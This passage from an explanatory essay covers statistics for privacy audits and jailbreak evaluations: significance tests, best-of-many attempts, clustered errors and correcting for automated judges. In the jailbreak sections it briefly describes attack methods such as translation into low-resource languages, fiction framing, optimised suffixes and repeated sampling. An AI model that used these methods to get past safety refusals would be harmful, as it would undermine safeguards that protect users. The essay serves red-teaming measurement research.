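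*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into guesses, because the scores appear to be nearly Gaussian. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) extends the binomial argument to existing models whose developers did not choose the records by coin toss. If a record has probability π of being a member given its content, the odds of a correct guess are at most e^ε times π/(1 − π), or e^ε times (1 − π)/π if π is below 1/2. At π = 0.8 and ε = 0, the chance rate is 0.8, which is what a blind guesser would score. The auditor has to know π, though, and the WikiMIA results show how easily researchers can underestimate what the content reveals.

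### More guesses or more models

More guesses about one model are enough for an auditor trying to refute a claimed ε, provided the attack has a real signal to find. The guarantee has to hold in every run, so one model that leaks too much is valid evidence against it. More guesses are also enough for a claim about the trained model itself, such as how many of its canaries an attacker could identify.

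A claim about the training method's typical leakage requires testing additional trained models. Suppose 90% of guesses are right in half of all training runs and 60% in the other half, for an average of 75%. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses about one model will get a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92% or 57% to 63%, and neither contains the average. The corresponding lower bounds on ε are about 2.0 and 0.3. Both are valid, since such an algorithm has an ε of at least about 2.2, but an auditor who tested only one model could not tell that the other result was equally likely.

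Extra guesses about one model barely reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 75%, an estimate of that average from 10,000 guesses about one model has a standard error of 5.0 points. Spreading the same number of guesses over ten models reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

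Real audits vary in this way. Keinan and colleagues give standard errors of about 0.01 for their averages over 200 simulated runs, which implies that single bounds had a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 around an average of 0.49. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that one run can give a valid bound but that averaging over several is more representative. Anyone who claims that one training method leaks less than another therefore needs several models from each.

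A claim about one particular record also requires training new models, because each run provides only one guess about that record. Detecting rare failures requires new models too. If a method leaks everything in 1% of runs, an auditor needs 299 models to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once, however many canaries each model contains.

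## Jailbreak success rates: repeated prompts, judge errors and comparisons

A privacy audit compares an attack's accuracy with a limit that the privacy guarantee fixes in advance. Jailbreak papers more often compare two observed success rates, to show that a new attack beats an old one or that one model is safer than another. Both rates have sampling error, and they may not measure the same thing.

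Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when comparing attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful. In their hypothetical example, a team's new jailbreak, T, has an ASR of 65% on some system, while a competing jailbreak, C, has 40%. T succeeded more often in these tests, but the team can only infer that it would also do so on other prompts of the same kind, and luck could make that inference wrong. Claiming that T is the better attack also requires that the two rates are the right ones to compare.

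Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing two ASRs. It must make sense to compare the success probabilities that the ASRs estimate (conceptual coherence), and the ASRs must measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

### Thirteen successes against eight

The example has no trial counts. Suppose the team tried each jailbreak on a separate set of 20 prompts, so that T succeeded 13 times and C 8 times.

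If the two jailbreaks were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.102 that 13 or more of the 21 successes would belong to T. A count of 8 or fewer for T is just as probable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.20. A gap of 25 percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a difference with only 20 trials of each attack. The same rates with 100 trials each would give a p-value below 0.001. If the true success probabilities are 0.65 and 0.40, a study needs nearly 70 trials of each attack for an 80% chance of reaching significance.

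Fisher's test is conservative in the same way as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals built from it contain the true value too often in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. With uniform priors, the posteriors here are Beta(14, 8) for T and Beta(9, 13) for C, and the posterior probability that T has the higher success probability is 94%. Bowyer and colleagues also cite a 1969 result that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. The one-sided p-value of 0.102 is the posterior probability that C is better if the prior consists only of one imagined failure for T and one imagined success for C.

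An interval for the difference is more informative than either probability. Bowyer and colleagues mention a 1998 method that combines the two Wilson intervals. It gives an interval from 5 points in C's favour to 50 points in T's favour.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Two rates can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict. Suppose the counts were 26 of 40 and 16 of 40, the same 65% and 40% with twice as many trials. The 95% Wilson intervals, 0.50 to 0.78 and 0.26 to 0.55, overlap, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.043.

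This is because independent errors partly cancel. If each rate has a standard error of s, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 · s, or 1.41s. A gap of 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.8s, is therefore significant at the 0.05 level. But two 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.9s, so requiring separate intervals is equivalent to testing at a level of about 0.006. Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a difference between independent samples of similar size, but rates whose intervals overlap may also differ significantly.

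### The same prompts for both attacks

Researchers usually try competing attacks on the same prompts. The results of two attacks are then not independent, because both tend to fail on prompts that the model firmly refuses. As with the blind classifiers, McNemar's test handles this by using only the prompts on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the attacks are equally effective, each is the successful one on such a prompt with probability 1/2.

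Several arrangements of 20 shared prompts give 13 successes against 8:

| Both succeed | Only T succeeds | Only C succeeds | Both fail | Two-sided McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.36 |

The middle row is roughly what unrelated outcomes would produce, and its p-value is close to Fisher's. The first row is stronger evidence, because T broke every prompt that C broke and five more. If a paper reports only 65% and 40%, readers can't tell which row applies.

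Sometimes the totals alone can show that one agent's lead over another is not significant. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave eight AI agents the same 40 tasks, each to exploit a known software vulnerability. The best agent succeeded on 27 and the next best on 23. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the best agent solved every task the other did and four more, but even that gives a p-value of 0.125, so the lead is not significant however the two agents' successes overlapped.

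The totals alone are sometimes enough to show a significant difference between two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on the same 50 harmful requests. Against one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 32, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 16. Even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, which is the case least favourable to finding a difference, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The paper claims no statistical significance for any of its differences, and this pair is one of many in its table, so a correction for multiple comparisons such as Holm's could make the difference non-significant.

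Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons. With few questions, the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than their stated coverage. A Bayesian model that included the correlation between the two systems did best. They didn't evaluate McNemar's test, which avoids the problem because it needs no normal approximation.

### One attempt against the best of many

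Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of attempts. In the first comparison, rewriting could produce up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both could produce at most five, DeepInception led by 50 points instead of trailing by 32. The paired p-value for a gap that large is below 0.001 in any arrangement. Luck explains neither result well, yet they point in opposite directions, because each compares the attacks under different rules. (The second experiment also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not be the only cause.)

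Chouldechova and colleagues find the same problem in a well-known comparison from 2023. The reported ASR was 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies a model's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But GCG got one response per prompt, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the one that looked most harmful. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A larger sample would not make the comparison fair, and Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

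In most papers, "attack success rate" means the share of harmful requests for which an attack eventually succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed, although the name could describe either.

To measure the effect, they repeated the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, with the same 100 harmful prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. The attack success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

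The average did not show how individual prompts changed. At higher temperatures, success became less likely for many prompts, but more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. Suppose one prompt's success probability falls from 1 to 0.95 and another's rises from 0 to 0.05. The average for a single attempt does not change. Over 49 attempts, the first prompt is still almost certain to succeed at least once, but the second prompt's chance of doing so rises from 0 to 92%.

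They also compared two ways of counting successes. In the first, the final judge looked at all 49 responses and counted a success if any of them passed. In the second, a separate scoring model picked one response, and the judge ruled only on that one. The second rule gave a lower ASR, since the scoring model sometimes picks a response the judge rejects when the judge would have accepted another. The reduction was modest, perhaps partly because the two models were trained in the same way on similar data in the study that introduced them, so they tend to give high scores to the same responses.

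A fair comparison gives every jailbreak the same number of attempts as simply repeating the unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition on 160 prompts from an evaluation of 17 jailbreaks. The evaluation reported that 31% of the unmodified prompts succeeded against Llama 2 on a single attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the 95% interval for 83% of 160 is about 77% to 88%, so there is little evidence that even the best jailbreak did better than repetition.

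### Five attempts at one prompt are not five prompts

Repeated attempts at the same prompt also affect the interval. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how much random variation changes jailbreak results by running each attack with five random seeds. An appendix describes Wilson intervals calculated from 5,000 results, with five seeds for each of 1,000 prompts. The formula treats these results as independent, but five attempts at one prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

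The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if attempts at the same prompt are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts at each prompt, every result is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the overall rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. So n results carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 pairs are worth 5,000/3, or about 1,667 independent trials. For an ASR of 50%, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. Adding seeds helps less and less. However many seeds each prompt gets, 1,000 prompts can never be worth more than 1,000/ρ, or 2,000 trials.

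Both margins are small at this size, but Monteuuis and colleagues also mention an evaluation set of 10 prompts, where one changed result moves the ASR by 10 points. Five seeds on 10 prompts give 50 pairs, which are equivalent to about 17 independent trials at the same correlation. The margin around 50% would then be about 22 points, compared with 13 for 50 independent trials.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, so researchers estimate its effect from the data. Clustered standard errors do this by adding up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

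SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over prompts of (successes − expected successes)² )

where the expected number is the overall rate times the number of attempts at that prompt. Suppose the 13 successes in 20 came from five attempts at each of four prompts, with 5, 5, 3 and 0 successes. At a rate of 0.65, each prompt should have had 3.25, so the deviations are 1.75, 1.75, −0.25 and −3.25. The clustered standard error is 0.205, almost twice the 0.107 that treats the trials as independent, and the 20 attempts are worth about five.

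Four prompts are far too few to rely on that 0.205, since a single unusual prompt accounts for most of it. A hierarchical Bayesian model does better with few prompts, because it includes the uncertainty about how much they vary. Like SABER, the one that Bowyer and colleagues use gives each prompt t its own success probability θₜ from a beta distribution, here centred on the overall probability θ:

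θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Prompts have similar success rates when d is large, but when d is small, most either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The within-prompt correlation is 1/(d + 1), so it is 0.5 when d = 1. The analyst puts priors on θ and d and updates both with the data. For the four prompts above, fixing d at 1 and using a uniform prior on θ gives a 95% credible interval for θ of about 0.28 to 0.90. Treating the 20 attempts as independent would give 0.43 to 0.82.

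Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered datasets of 3 to 100 questions. The ordinary intervals, including Wilson's and Clopper–Pearson's, covered the true value too rarely, and clustered standard errors did not fix this in small samples. Only the hierarchical model kept its coverage at every size. It also did well when they drew θ from distributions that did not match its prior. But they always drew d from the distribution the model assumes, so the simulations do not show what happens if prompts vary much more or less than the analyst expects.

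A simpler way to compare two attacks with several attempts per prompt is to calculate the difference between their success rates on each prompt. The sign-flipping permutation test from the membership inference case then applies to these differences and doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

Resampling can give badly wrong confidence intervals for a best-of-many rate, the share of behaviours broken at least once in many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a simulation with 100 harmful behaviours and 100 attempts at each, where every attempt had a 1% chance of success. The true rate is 63.4%, but nominal 95% resampling intervals contained it in only 4% of datasets. This is probably because a resample can lose a behaviour's only success but cannot create one where there was none, so the intervals are too low. The study therefore uses only their lower ends, as cautious bounds. It also reran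 four experiments with a second seed. The number of behaviours broken barely changed in three of them, but in the fourth it fell from 15 out of 100 to 8.

### Judges that make mistakes

All these calculations assume that each attempt is correctly labelled as a success or a failure. In most jailbreak studies an automated judge does the labelling, and its mistakes can introduce much more error than sampling does.

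Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, including one that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They tried this attack with 50 requests on each of three models. A judge that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success scored the attack 144 out of 150, the highest of the eight. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing each response was scored it 4 out of 150, the lowest. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

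For a judge, the TPR and the FPR are the shares of real successes and of real failures that it labels as successes. If the attack's true success probability is α, the judge will on average report a rate of

r = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

For an attack that never works, α is 0 and r equals the FPR. A judge with a 10% FPR will therefore report about 10 successes in 100 attempts, and the exact 95% interval of 5% to 18% will exclude zero. More attempts will narrow the interval around 10%, even though the true rate is 0. To show that an attack works at all, a researcher has to use 10% as the chance rate, which requires at least 5 reported successes in 20 trials.

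Taking the best of many responses makes false positives more likely. If the judge errs independently on each response, a useless attack with 49 attempts per prompt has a 99% chance of at least one false success on a given prompt when the judge's false positive rate is 10%, and a 39% chance when it is 1%. Real errors are probably not independent, but a judge that looks accurate on single responses can still be useless for scoring the best of many.

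Comparing two systems does not cancel the judge's errors if its TPR and FPR differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true success probability of 0.5 and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures would result if the TPR and FPR were 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. With 1,000 attempts on each system, the p-value for this non-existent difference would be below one in a billion.

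They cite evidence that this happens in practice. In one 2024 study, judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. The study's rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both attacks, its errors make a real difference in success rates look smaller but do not create a false one. A test of whether the two success rates are equal therefore remains valid but has less power.

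### Correcting for the judge

Solving the equation for α gives the corrected rate:

α = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% reports 65 successes in 100 independent attempts, the corrected rate is 0.55/0.80, or 69%. Dividing by 0.80 also makes the margin of error 1.25 times as wide. If the TPR exceeded the FPR by only 10 points, the margin would be ten times as wide. Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that language-model judges of adversarial attacks were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Compensating for a judge that poor would take an impractically large number of attempts.

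The error rates themselves come from a sample. Someone has to label some responses by hand and compare the judge's labels with theirs. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(r) + α² · Var(TPR) + (1 − α)² · Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose people labelled 50 real successes and 50 real failures, and the judge got 45 of each right. The margins of error are then:

| Calculation | Estimated success rate | 95% margin of error |
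|---|---|---|
| Judge's figure taken at face value, 100 attempts | 65% | ±9 points |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 69% | ±12 points |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from 100 labelled responses | 69% | ±14 points |
| The same, with 10,000 attempts instead of 100 | 69% | ±8 points |

The last row is close to the limit, beyond which only more hand-labelled responses help. These should come from the same attacks and models as the experiment, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each attack and model. They also note that few studies define success precisely, and without a definition nobody can measure the judge's error rate.

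*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) does part of this. Three people independently checked a subset of its judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. The paper uses Wilson intervals and names the test behind each statistical claim. It does not correct for multiple comparisons across its 30 combinations of attack and defence, but it calls the results it highlights from them purely descriptive.

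A judge may also call the same response harmful once and harmless the next time, because language models usually sample their answers at random. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a success only if the judge says "harmful" every time in, for example, ten calls. In their experiments, using ten calls instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the number of calls made no difference. For one attack, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ten-call ASR from 86% to 32%.

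The stricter count is not necessarily more accurate. A response that the judge labels harmful on 90% of calls gets that label on all ten calls only 35% of the time, even if it really is harmful. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the labels more repeatable, but a judge that mistakes a translated question for an answer will then do so every time.

### What a survey of published flaws left out

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls:

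- training data that attackers may have poisoned
- unchecked labels from language models
- test data leaking into training
- training on the output of other models
- reliance on irrelevant features
- inputs cut off at the model's length limit
- sensitivity to the wording of prompts
- conclusions drawn about models that the researchers did not test
- failure to identify the exact model

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they had. The most common was failing to identify the model, which affected all of the work in 53 papers and part of it in another 9. Unchecked labels, including verdicts from unvalidated judges, definitely affected 14 papers and probably one more.

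Statistical uncertainty is not among the nine, so the review doesn't show how many of the 72 papers reported intervals or used too few trials. In the review's own experiments, Evertz and colleagues made about 1,000 attack attempts on each of several versions of OpenAI's models to show why the exact model matters. They reported the success rates without intervals. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had rates of 4.6% and 16.1%, a difference far too large to be due to chance if the attempts were independent. They also describe "smaller but still notable differences" for the other models, but the two versions of GPT-4 had rates of 9.6% and 8.1%, which gives a p-value of about 0.27. The attempts came from only 16 kinds of attack, so clustering would make that evidence even weaker.

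### When validity matters more than sample size

Chouldechova and colleagues say their main concern is validity, and that confidence intervals and hypothesis tests alone cannot make a comparison meaningful. In some of their examples, the problem is the choice of questions rather than the judge or the number of attempts. The researchers who evaluated 17 jailbreaks included a set of supposedly harmful questions about politics, and concluded from the high ASR that models were violating OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten questions and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one, arguably for seven, and clearly not for two. Another question in the same collection asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is not a safety failure, however many times researchers repeat the question.

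The argument that judge errors matter more than sampling error is strongest for large studies. With 1,000 independent attempts and a success rate of 65%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a judge that inflates the rate by 10 points distorts the result far more than chance does. With 20 attempts, the standard error is 11 points, about the same size as the judge's error, so researchers with few trials have to account for both.
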